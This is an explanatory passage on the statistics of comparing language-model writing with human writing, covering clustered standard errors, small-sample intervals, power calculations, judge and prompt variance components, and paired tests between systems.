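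Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier systems' results, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples for both tests. A study with five authors could use the correlation from an earlier study with many authors. The two studies should use similar models and kinds of writing, because the correlation varied considerably from one coding system to another.

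### Weighting changes the question

When some clusters have more items than others, the researcher must decide whether the larger clusters should count for more. In Li and Bakker's Community Notes comparison, the model's win rate was 52.3% over all 1,020 pairs of notes, but 46.4% when each of the 606 posts counted equally.

Ten times as many posts would narrow the 95% intervals around both figures but wouldn't make the figures agree, because one describes the typical pair and the other the typical post. Both intervals include 50%, so neither figure establishes a winner. A reader who saw only one figure would probably guess wrong about which side of 50% the other is on.

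The interval around 52.3% is also too narrow. It matches what the shortcut formula gives for 1,020 independent pairs, but pairs on the same post usually share the model's note, and a poor note tends to lose every comparison. If the model won either all or none of the pairs on each post, and every post had the same number of pairs, the margin would grow from 3.1 to about 4.0 points. Unequal numbers of pairs per post would widen it further.

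Li and Bakker also compared the verdicts of people who had rated both notes in a pair. They gave the two notes the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases they preferred the model's note 54.4% of the time, which differs significantly from 50%. The standard error for that test clusters the verdicts by rater, so it accounts for the habits of individual raters, but it does not account for many raters judging the same pair. The 21,978 verdicts cover only 1,186 pairs of notes, so the result is better evidence of what new raters would prefer among these notes than of how the model would do on new posts.

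### Small samples

If a model wins on all 20 prompts, its item scores have no spread, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because 20 wins don't rule out losses on other prompts.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by using the error that each possible true win rate would produce, instead of the error at the observed win rate. It contains every true rate $p$ that satisfies

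$$|W - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $W = 1$ and $n = 20$, this works out to $p \ge 20/(20 + 1.96^2)$, or 0.839. The interval is therefore about 84% to 100%. Two other methods give similar results:

| Method | 19 wins out of 20 | 20 wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate ± 1.96 standard errors | 85.2% to 104.8% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
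| Bayesian, all win rates equally likely beforehand | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), simulated how often intervals like these contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

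The *bootstrap* did poorly as well. It draws new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If all 20 observed scores are wins, every new sample contains only wins, and the interval again has zero width.

The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same distribution that the method assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried rates from other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones. The simulation also puts the ordinary interval at a disadvantage, because many of the true rates lie near 0 or 1, where that interval is least reliable. For 120 wins out of 200, the two intervals are nearly the same: the Wilson interval is 53.1% to 66.5% and the ordinary one is 53.2% to 66.8%. Miller's formula is fine for a result like System A's, provided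 the items are independent.

The choice of method depends mostly on the data:

- The Wilson interval suits a small number of independent wins and losses, and any win rate near 0% or 100%. It costs nothing to use it with large samples too.
- The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage. It is usually wider than necessary, so it makes sense when missing the true value would be worse than being vague.
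- Bayesian intervals can handle small samples with ties or clusters, which the standard Wilson and exact formulas cannot. In the simulations of clustered data by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. The report should state what the model assumed beforehand.
- The bootstrap is useful when there are many items and the statistic or the sampling scheme is too complicated for a formula. It should resample whole clusters, and it does not rescue a small sample.

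### How many prompts to collect

The same formula can show in advance whether a study is large enough. *Power* is the chance of getting a statistically significant result when the true win rate differs from 50% by a given amount, $\delta$. Adapting Miller's formula for two models to a single win rate gives the number of independent items needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

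The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. If the judge has to pick a winner every time, the variance $\sigma^2$ is close to 0.25. Detecting a true win rate of 60% then takes about 195 items, 55% takes about 780, and 52% takes about 4,900. Ties lower the variance, so if a tenth of the items are ties, about 705 items are enough to detect 55%.

A study with 200 prompts is therefore just large enough to detect an advantage like System A's, and would still miss it one time in five. If System B's true win rate is 53%, such a study would get a significant result only about one time in seven, so a non-significant result is weak evidence about whether B is better than the human authors.

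When several texts come from the same author, the number of prompts needed rises by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of texts per author and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for texts by the same author. With ten texts per author and a correlation of 0.05, the 780 prompts needed to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power become about 1,130, from 113 authors. At the same correlation, a study with fewer than 40 authors could not reach that power with any number of prompts.

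### Several texts for each prompt

A language model can write many texts for one prompt at little cost, while every new human reference takes an author's time. Averaging the results of $K$ generations removes part of the error. Miller divides an item's score into its long-run average for that prompt, $x_i$, and a random part that changes with each generation, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The variance of the win rate is then

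$$\text{Var}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{average of } \sigma_i^2}{K}\right)$$

Generating more responses per prompt shrinks only the last term. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about a test with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. The test has 1,600 responses, but the extra responses don't reduce the variation between prompts.

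How much this helps depends on what a 60% win rate consists of. If the model has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, all the variation comes from the generations, and four texts per prompt halve the standard error. If it always wins on 60% of the prompts and always loses on the others, extra texts change nothing. Miller works through a case in between, where the chance of winning is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1:

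| Generations per prompt | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

Four times as many prompts would have halved the standard error, a larger reduction than even unlimited generations per prompt would achieve here. Generating two to four texts per prompt is sensible when human references are scarce, but generating more reduces the standard error only slightly further.

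Wang found larger gains on tests with right and wrong answers. Randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, but Wang was comparing two models, and much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out in such comparisons. That variation doesn't cancel out in a single win rate against human texts.

Some benchmarks run the same questions several times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores, which readers can easily mistake for the standard error over prompts. Wang points out that this standard deviation leaves out the variation due to the choice of questions. For a model that always wins on the same 60% of prompts, the standard deviation would be zero, while the standard error over 200 prompts would be 3.5 percentage points.

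Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, does not solve the problem either. Miller shows that it can turn random variation within prompts, which averaging over repeated outputs would remove, into fixed differences between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that remains after averaging, from 1/12 to 1/4. A lower temperature also changes the writing, so the win rate would apply to a different way of using the model.

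Generating more model stories for a prompt does not change the human story. If an author happened to write a poor lighthouse story, all four of the model's stories are compared with it, and averaging the four results does not remove that bad luck.

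## What the standard error over prompts leaves out

A source of variation adds to the standard error over prompts only if it changes from one prompt to the next. A model that writes a new story for every prompt will write some better than others, which spreads out the item scores and increases the standard error. The same happens when a different person wrote each human reference. But if one judge reads all 200 items, that judge's tastes affect every score and can raise or lower the win rate without spreading the scores out. The standard error is therefore much the same whether the judge's tastes are typical or unusual.

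*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, lists sampling methods, hardware, random changes in the test environment and the evaluation procedure itself as sources of variability. For a win rate against human texts, these matter most:

| Source | Included in the standard error if | Left out if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | always | |
| The model's generations | each prompt gets a new text | |
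| Human authors | each prompt has a different author | a few people wrote all the references and the error does not allow for it |
| Judges | each item has a different judge | the same judge or panel reads everything |
| Judge instructions | the wording varies from item to item | every item uses the same wording |

### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call a factor *random* if its values in the study are a sample from a larger set that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and *fixed* if they are the only values of interest. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) explains that in a standard psychology experiment, the participants are a random factor and the experimental conditions are a fixed one. A typical win-rate study treats prompts as random and the judge as fixed, usually without mentioning either choice.

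Psychologists have argued about this choice for decades. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, averages each person's times, and finds that people consistently read the nouns faster. Another 50 people would probably read these nouns faster too. But the experimenter wanted to learn about nouns and verbs in general, and these nouns may just happen to be short or familiar. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called the mistake of generalizing to other words from such a result the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that Coleman had raised the problem in 1964.

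Experimenters often responded by running the test twice, once over people and once over words. Each test gives an $F$ statistic, which for two conditions is the squared ratio of the difference to its standard error. Clark's solution was to combine them:

$$\frac{1}{\min F'} = \frac{1}{F_{\text{people}}} + \frac{1}{F_{\text{words}}}$$

The combined test in effect adds the squared standard error over words to the squared standard error over people. It is harder to pass than separate tests over people and over words. In an example from Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, a difference was significant over people and marginally significant over words, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.195.

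Ignoring variation between words can greatly increase the rate of false positives. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that, in extreme cases, the rate was at least ten times what the experimenter intended. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time.

The problem extends beyond words. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued that a study of any category needs several examples of it whenever the examples might differ. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed how to analyse experiments in which both the participants and the things they respond to are samples, using a mixed model that estimates both kinds of variation at once. In the 2016 review, they write that researchers still commonly average over the words or faces in an experiment,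 or ignore which therapist treated which patient, and that this probably causes many failures to replicate published results.

Wolsiefer and colleagues write that when a study ignores variation between stimuli, its results generalize to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. Similarly, the results of a win-rate study with one judge generalize to new prompts only if the same judge reads the texts.

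Matching helps with part of the problem. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) replied to what they saw as misconceptions about Clark's argument. Schuurman summarizes their point as follows: differences between words distort the comparison much less if the experimenter carefully matches the words in the two conditions. A win-rate study is well matched in this way because the model and the human author answer the same prompt, so a dull prompt handicaps both. But matching does not remove the effect of the judge's preferences, since the judge is choosing between the two kinds of writing.

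### Splitting the variance

Suppose every judge on a panel reads every item. The verdict of judge $j$ on item $i$ is then a sum of four parts:

$$v_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run win rate over all prompts and judges of the relevant kind, $a_i$ is how much better or worse the model does on prompt $i$, and $b_j$ is how much more or less often judge $j$ picks the model than the average judge does. The residual $e_{ij}$ contains everything else, including a judge's particular reaction to a particular story. The variances of $a$, $b$ and $e$ are the *variance components*. With $n_p$ prompts and $n_j$ judges, the variance of the win rate is approximately

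$$\text{Var}(W) \approx \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_j}$$

In an invented example, the variance components are 0.04 for prompts, 0.01 for judges and 0.19 for the residual. They add up to 0.24, the variance of a verdict with no ties when the win rate is 60% (0.6 × 0.4). The judge component is the smallest of the three, but its square root is 0.1, so individual judges' long-run win rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points.

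With 200 prompts and three judges, the variance terms are 0.00020 for prompts, 0.00333 for judges and 0.00032 for the residual. If the claim is about these three judges, a repeat of the study would use the same three, so the judge term drops out and the standard error is √0.00052, or 0.023. The ordinary formula gives the same figure if the researcher first averages the three verdicts on each prompt. If the claim extends to other judges like these, the judge term must be included, and the standard error is √0.00385, or 0.062. For a win rate of 60%, this widens the 95% interval from about 56% to 64% to about 48% to 72%.

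Doubling the number of prompts lowers the second figure only from 0.062 to 0.060. Even unlimited prompts would leave it at 0.058. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for other designs with the same components:

| Design | Verdicts | Claim about these judges | Claim about judges like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 judge | 200 | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| 200 prompts, 3 judges | 600 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
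| 400 prompts, 3 judges | 1,200 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| 200 prompts, 6 judges | 1,200 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 60 prompts, 10 judges | 600 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 200 prompts, a new judge for each | 200 | – | 3.5 |

For the broader claim, 200 verdicts from 200 judges are better evidence than 1,200 verdicts from three. That design is feasible with human readers but much harder with language models, because there are not 200 independently developed ones.

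A real study has to estimate the components from its own verdicts. If the three judges' win rates were 49.5%, 60% and 70.5%, the variance of these rates would be 0.0110. Part of that variance is noise, because each judge's win rate comes from only 200 items. Subtracting the noise (0.19/200, or about 0.001) leaves a judge component of 0.010. Variation between prompts doesn't enter this calculation because all three judges read the same prompts.

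An estimate based on three judges is very rough. As with the five authors earlier, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and here it should be about 4. The interval for judges in general would then run from about 35% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use.

The calculation is impossible with a single judge, because only the sum $\mu + b_1$ can be estimated. A win rate of 60% could come from a model that most judges prefer 60% of the time, or from a model at parity and a judge who is unusually generous to it. The 10.6 points in the first row of the table depend on a judge component that a one-judge study would have to take from another source.

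### Components in recent evaluations of models

Researchers in educational testing have split scores into components like this since the 1970s, under the name *generalizability theory*. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate how appropriate language learners' replies are. Its components cover the wording of the rating instructions, the choice of rating model, and repeated runs of the same model. The researcher estimates the components in one study, then uses them to predict how dependable other designs would be, as in the table above.

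The same tutorial distinguishes errors that change the order of the scores from errors that shift all of them up or down. A model that rates everyone harshly causes only the second kind. Shifting every system's win rate equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can change whether a model appears to beat human authors, because that depends on whether its win rate is above 50%.

Whether to treat judges as random depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both the writing tasks and the raters as random because its conclusions are meant to hold for other tasks and raters. Wang, by contrast, needs only two components of error, one for the choice of questions and one for randomness in the model's answers. Those are enough for most tests in mathematics or coding,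 where an answer key or software tests determine the grade. A writing test has no answer key, so the judge becomes another source of error.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) splits each score into the model's overall average, separate effects for the scenario, the generated text and the judge, and a residual. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concentrates on a judge's tendency to favor a particular system. It calls running more test items the field's "reflexive response" to noise and argues that more items cannot reduce the error this tendency causes. It also points out that a design with only one run per item can't separate a judge's stable reaction to a text from inconsistency. Separating them requires asking the same judge about the same texts again.

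Judge instructions are harder to classify. "Which story is better?" and "Which of these is the better story?" ask for the same thing, so a researcher could treat them as two draws from a set of equivalent wordings. "Which story is more original?" asks about a different quality. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts wordings as a random sample only if they measure the same thing, with the same task or criteria, answer format and scoring method. Averaging over such wordings shrinks their contribution to the error. For choices such as the judge model, its temperature or the scoring method, the paper recommends trying several and reporting how much the result changes. For example, a researcher who gets a win rate of 60% with one judge and 51% with another would report both.

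All these models are approximations. Adding effects directly to a win rate can produce impossible values, such as a 110% chance of winning on an easy prompt with a generous judge. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) avoids this by adding effects on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. It splits the judge's confidence in each verdict into effects of the item, the judge and the conditions under which the judge saw the texts. To check one judge's verdict on an item, it estimates the preference on that item from the other judges alone, which again requires more than one judge.

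### Many readers, few texts

Surveys of readers often do the opposite of benchmarks, using hundreds or thousands of judges and only a handful of texts. The error that matters in these surveys usually comes from the texts, not the readers.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published such a study in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. (The preprint, *Bot or Not*, reported 1,498 adults in this part of the study.) Readers rated a single story instead of choosing between two, so the study measured a difference in average ratings, not a win rate. ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line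 with readers' tastes* (2026).

About 280 people read each story, so the study measured each story's average rating precisely. But it included only three ChatGPT stories and three human-written ones. There are 20 ways to pick three stories out of six, so if authorship made no difference to the ratings, the ChatGPT stories would still take the top three places one time in 20, however many people read them.

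As an invented example, suppose readers rate stories from 1 to 7 and the ChatGPT stories average 0.3 points more (6% of 5). Ratings of the same story have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the true averages of stories of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.4. If only readers count as a sample, the standard error of the gap is 0.07, so the gap is more than four standard errors. Including the variation between stories raises the standard error to 0.33, which is larger than the gap. The gap would be significant for stories in general only if the standard deviation of the true averages were below about 0.1.

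The result is good evidence that similar readers would prefer these three ChatGPT stories to these three human ones, but weak evidence about ChatGPT and human authors in general.

In two further tests, Sears and Weisberg asked a total of about 900 other readers to guess who had written each story. Il Foglio reports that 39% of the answers were right in one test and 52% in the other. If the readers were split about evenly between the tests, the 13-point gap is too large to be explained by chance differences between the two groups of readers. The choice of stories may partly explain it, or the procedure may have differed.

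In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues sampled many more texts. They collected stories from 100 students, had ChatGPT write on similar prompts, and randomly assigned 380 readers to stories from the pool of 200. Readers of the ChatGPT stories were less absorbed, the reverse of what Sears and Weisberg found. The two groups did not differ in how entertaining they found the stories. With the same invented standard deviations as before, this design has a standard error of about 0.16, half that of the six-story design, even though it had less than a quarter as many readers.

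The larger sample of stories is a reason to have more trust that the study's result holds beyond the texts it used, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Students wrote the human stories in that sample, and the two studies may have used different versions of ChatGPT.

At the other extreme, Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, asked 20 people to read two stories by ChatGPT and one by Alberto Moravia, without telling them who wrote which. With only one human story, we cannot separate what readers think of human writing, of Moravia and of that particular story. The human-author component cannot be estimated from one author, just as the judge component cannot be estimated from one judge.

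### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers to choose between passages by well-known writers and passages by Claude Opus 4.5. SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and that 54% preferred the AI passages. With that many readers, the standard error over readers is about 0.2 points, so 54% appears to be about 20 standard errors above 50%.

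But the quiz had only five pairs of passages. A post on the forum LessWrong, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, gives the split for each:

| Genre | Human passage from | Chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | *Blood Meridian* (Cormac McCarthy) | 50% |
| Fantasy | *A Wizard of Earthsea* (Ursula K. Le Guin) | 49% |
| Science writing | *The Demon-Haunted World* (Carl Sagan) | 65% |
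| Historical fiction | *Wolf Hall* (Hilary Mantel) | 44% |
| Poetry | "The Fish" (Elizabeth Bishop) | 48% |

These shares average 51.2%, which is lower than the headline figure of 54%. The headline figure may be the share of people who chose the AI passage more often than not, or the two sets of numbers may date from different days.

The AI passage won a clear majority in only one of the five pairs, the Sagan pair. Without it, the average falls to 47.8%, which puts the human authors ahead. The five shares have a standard deviation of 8 points, which gives a standard error over pairs of 3.6 points. With the multiplier for five observations, 2.78, the 95% interval around 51.2% runs from about 41% to 61%. Another 86,000 readers would barely reduce that standard error. If other pairs vary as much as these, the quiz would need about 65 pairs to reduce it to one point.

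Even this wider interval assumes that the five pairs are a random sample, which they are not, because an AI chose the human passages. *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026) quotes the quiz's introduction, which says the paper asked AI "to choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. The blogger thought some of the human samples were not especially good and that many readers of American poetry would recognize one. If the AI tended to pick passages that it could easily outdo, or famous ones that readers knew, adding more passages chosen the same way would not remove the bias.

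It is also unclear what the readers' choices measure. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read calls the quiz a "deeply defective experiment" and suggests that people in such tests first guess which passage a person wrote and then prefer that one. On this view, the quiz measures how well readers recognize AI style more than how much they like it. Read still thinks most people probably prefer well-prompted AI writing when they don't know its source. The five splits neither confirm nor refute this, because they are compatible with a modest general preference in either direction.

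### Random variation and bias

Random variation averages out as the sample grows. *Bias* is the difference between the long-run value of an estimate and the value the researcher wants to know, and a larger sample of the same kind leaves it unchanged. The two combine in a simple way:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

The standard error over prompts measures sampling variation and leaves out the judge's bias. Suppose readers would prefer the model's text 52% of the time, but a judge that favors long texts would pick it 60% of the time in the long run. With 200 items, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval contains 52% in about 35 studies out of 100. With 800 items, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, and the interval contains 52% in about 3 studies out of 1,000.

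Whether a judge's leaning counts as variance or bias depends on how the study chooses its judges. If a study uses one judge throughout, that judge's leaning biases any claim about judges in general. If it draws judges at random from a large group, their leanings are part of the random variation, and using more judges reduces the effect on the average.

If all the judges share a leaning, it biases the win rate in both designs whenever the claim is about anyone other than those judges. The judge component does not capture this bias, because it measures only how much the judges differ from one another. If three model judges give win rates of 59%, 60% and 61%, the component is close to zero and the standard error is small. But the three may agree because they are right, or because their developers trained them on similar data.

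Some evidence for the second possibility comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which had nine language models answer about 1,000 questions with known answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one question. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the same arithmetic as for texts by one author shows how few independent opinions that leaves:

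$$\frac{9}{1 + (9-1)\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The models were choosing correct labels, not judging stories, so the figure may differ for writing. Some of the overlap also comes from questions that would be hard for anyone. Still, a unanimous vote from nine models is weaker evidence than one from nine independent readers. The study could not have found the 51 unanimous mistakes without correct answers or human verdicts to compare with.

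### Claims about one judge or one set of texts

Treating texts or judges as fixed is sometimes correct, as *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* also points out. A company's own five copywriters can be the only authors that matter to it, and a magazine's one fiction editor can be the only judge. If a company already uses a particular language model to filter its drafts and wants to know how many of a new system's drafts would pass, that model can be the only judge that matters.

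*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) explicitly accepts the judge's criterion as given and examines whether the procedure recovers the judge's own answer. This question is narrower but still not trivial, because when a model judge scores many texts in one session, each score can depend on the previous one, the first few scores can differ from the rest, and scores can be higher overall in one session than in another. Even a fixed judge's scores therefore vary randomly, and texts scored in the same session form a cluster.

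A claim can also cover a specific pool of judges, rather than one judge or all possible judges. *CyclicJudge* defines its target as the average verdict of such a pool and draws some of its judges at random. If the three judges in the earlier example were drawn at random from a pool of nine, and the claim covered only those nine, the standard error would be about 5.2 points instead of 6.2. If all nine judged every item, it would fall to about 1.7 points, because the selection of judges would no longer add any error.

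The 200 item scores can support the claim that "this judge preferred system A's stories to these authors' stories on 60% of prompts, with a standard error of 3.3 points". A headline should not broaden this to "Readers prefer system A to human authors" with the same standard error, because the broader claim covers other judges and other authors, and the standard error doesn't account for variation among either.

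## Deciding whether one system is better than another

System A's win rate is 60% and system B's is 53%, but on another 200 prompts the 7-point gap might have been 2 points or 12.

### Reading error bars

On a chart with error bars of one standard error, A's bar runs from 56.7% to 63.3% and B's from 49.6% to 56.4%. The bars don't overlap, so many readers would conclude that A is better. If the same chart used 95% intervals, the bars would run from 53.6% to 66.4% and from 46.4% to 59.6%. These overlap a lot, so many readers would conclude there is no difference.

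A proper test uses the standard error of the gap. If the two win rates are independent, their variances add up:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{0.033^2 + 0.034^2} = 0.047$$

The gap of 0.07 is therefore $z = 1.48$ standard errors. If the true difference were zero, a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time (p = 0.14), so the gap is not significant at the 5% level.

The same formula shows what it means when two error bars just touch. For independent estimates with equal standard errors:

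| Width of each bar | Gap when the bars just touch | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 standard error (68% interval) | 2 standard errors | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| ±1.39 standard errors (83% interval) | 2.77 standard errors | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| ±1.96 standard errors (95% interval) | 3.92 standard errors | 2.77 | 0.006 |

Bars of one standard error can separate when the evidence is weak, while 95% intervals can overlap when the difference is significant.

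Arawjo (2026) argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies should plot 95% intervals. A bar of one standard error on each side has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but people read it as nearly certain to contain it. Many charts also don't specify what their bars represent. Arawjo gives the example of an Anthropic chart whose bars are labeled only as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling the answers to a fixed set of problems, the bars leave out the uncertainty from which problems were chosen for the test.

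Arawjo acknowledges that readers who look for overlap between 95% intervals will be too cautious, but considers this acceptable because benchmarks are so noisy. Arawjo also suggests drawing bars that are solid over the 95% interval and fade out towards the 99.9% interval, to discourage all-or-nothing readings. This works well for showing how uncertain each win rate is, but a simpler way to show whether A is better than B is to plot the difference between their win rates with its own 95% interval.

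### Paired differences

The calculation above treats A's and B's results as if they came from separate sets of prompts. But both systems competed with the same human stories. If the human author wrote a poor lighthouse story, both probably won on that prompt, and this tells us nothing about which is better. Subtracting B's score from A's on each item removes the luck they share. With $d_i$ for the difference on item $i$ and $\bar{d}$ for the average difference, the *paired* standard error is

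$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar{d})^2} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' item scores. The result for A and B depends heavily on $r$:

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | z | p | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 4.7 points | 1.5 | 0.14 | −2.3 to 16.3 points |
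| 0.3 | 4.0 points | 1.8 | 0.08 | −0.7 to 14.7 points |
| 0.5 | 3.3 points | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.5 to 13.5 points |
| 0.7 | 2.6 points | 2.7 | 0.007 | 1.9 to 12.1 points |

The gap becomes significant at a correlation of about 0.43. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by the fraction $r$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller puts the reduction at a third in a worked example with this correlation, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

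Every row of the table is compatible with the same published results, "60% ± 3.3" and "53% ± 3.4". A reader who has only those numbers cannot run the paired test, only the unpaired one, which is too cautious when the correlation is positive. Miller recommends that reports comparing models include the differences, their paired standard errors and the correlations, and illustrates why with an invented example. One model leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, but neither lead is significant. The other model's 2.5-point lead on the third test is significant because that test has 5,000 questions.

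The *sign test* is a simpler alternative that needs no standard error. It counts the items on which A scored higher than B and those on which B scored higher than A, and ignores the rest. Here is one way the 200 items could fall, with a correlation of 0.5:

| | B wins | B ties | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 80 | 6 | 24 | 110 |
| A ties | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20 |
| A loses | 14 | 7 | 49 | 70 |
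| Total | 98 | 16 | 86 | 200 |

A scored higher on 43 items (6 + 24 + 13), B on 25 (4 + 14 + 7), and they scored the same on 132. If the systems were equally good, each of the 68 differing items would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 43 to 25 would then happen about 4% of the time, so the sign test gives a p of about 0.04, close to the result of the paired test. When every item is a win or a loss, the sign test is the exact version of *McNemar's test*. It needs the counts in the table's inner cells, so it can't be computed from a report that lists only each system's total wins, ties and losses.

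Other methods for a single win rate also apply to the differences between two systems. If five authors wrote the human references, the researcher should cluster the differences by author. The correction will often be smaller than for a single win rate, because a weak author gives both systems extra wins, which largely cancel in the difference. Averaging several generated texts per prompt helps more than it does for a single win rate, because the systems don't share the random variation between generations, and reducing it raises the correlation between their results.

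Pairing can cancel some of the judge's bias. If a judge is too generous to all AI writing, both win rates rise, perhaps by similar amounts, and the gap between them stays about right. But pairing can't correct the wider gap that results when a judge favors A's style in particular.

### Significant for one system but not the other

System A's win rate is three standard errors above 50% and System B's is only 0.9 above, but this doesn't show that A is better than B. A non-significant result doesn't mean that B's true win rate is 50%. B's interval reaches 59.6%, almost as high as A's estimate.

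It is a mistake to conclude that one system is better than another because only its win rate is significantly above 50%. Suppose two systems write for 200 prompts and the judge never calls a tie. One wins 114 times, for a win rate of 57% and a 95% interval of 50.1% to 63.9%. The other wins 112 times, for 56% and an interval of 49.1% to 62.9%. Only the first result is significantly above 50%, but the systems differ by just two wins.

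One system will often significantly beat the human authors while an equally good system doesn't, just by chance. If both have a true win rate of 57%, each has about an even chance of a significant result on 200 prompts. If a researcher tests them on separate sets of 200 prompts, only one will get a significant result about half the time.

Two systems with win rates of 60% and 75% can both beat the human authors by a statistically significant margin and also differ significantly from each other.

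### When both systems face a third text

A paired test can show that system A beats the human text more often than system B does, which is not quite the same as showing that judges prefer A's stories to B's.

Under some assumptions, two systems' win rates against human texts predict how often one system would beat the other. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual method for turning comparisons into rankings, gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two strengths. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with human texts and B wins 53%, their log-odds are 0.41 and 0.12. The difference is 0.29, so A should beat B in about 57% of direct comparisons.

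Real comparisons can depart from this model even when the judge is perfectly consistent. In the table of 200 items above, a consistent judge would prefer A's story on the 43 prompts where A scored higher and B's on the 25 where B did. But on 129 prompts both systems beat the human text or both lost to it, so those results don't show which system's story is better. If the judge prefers B's story on 80 of those prompts and A's on the other 49, and calls a tie on the three where both systems tied with the human text, A wins only 47% of the direct comparisons. This could happen if A rarely writes a bad story but B's good stories are better than A's.

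Average win rates can form a cycle even when the judge's ranking on each prompt is coherent. Suppose the judge ranks the stories A, B, human on one prompt; B, human, A on another; and human, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats the human story on two, and the human story beats A on two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains inconsistent choices by a single model in the same way. A model may combine several coherent orderings, and the mixture can contain cycles.

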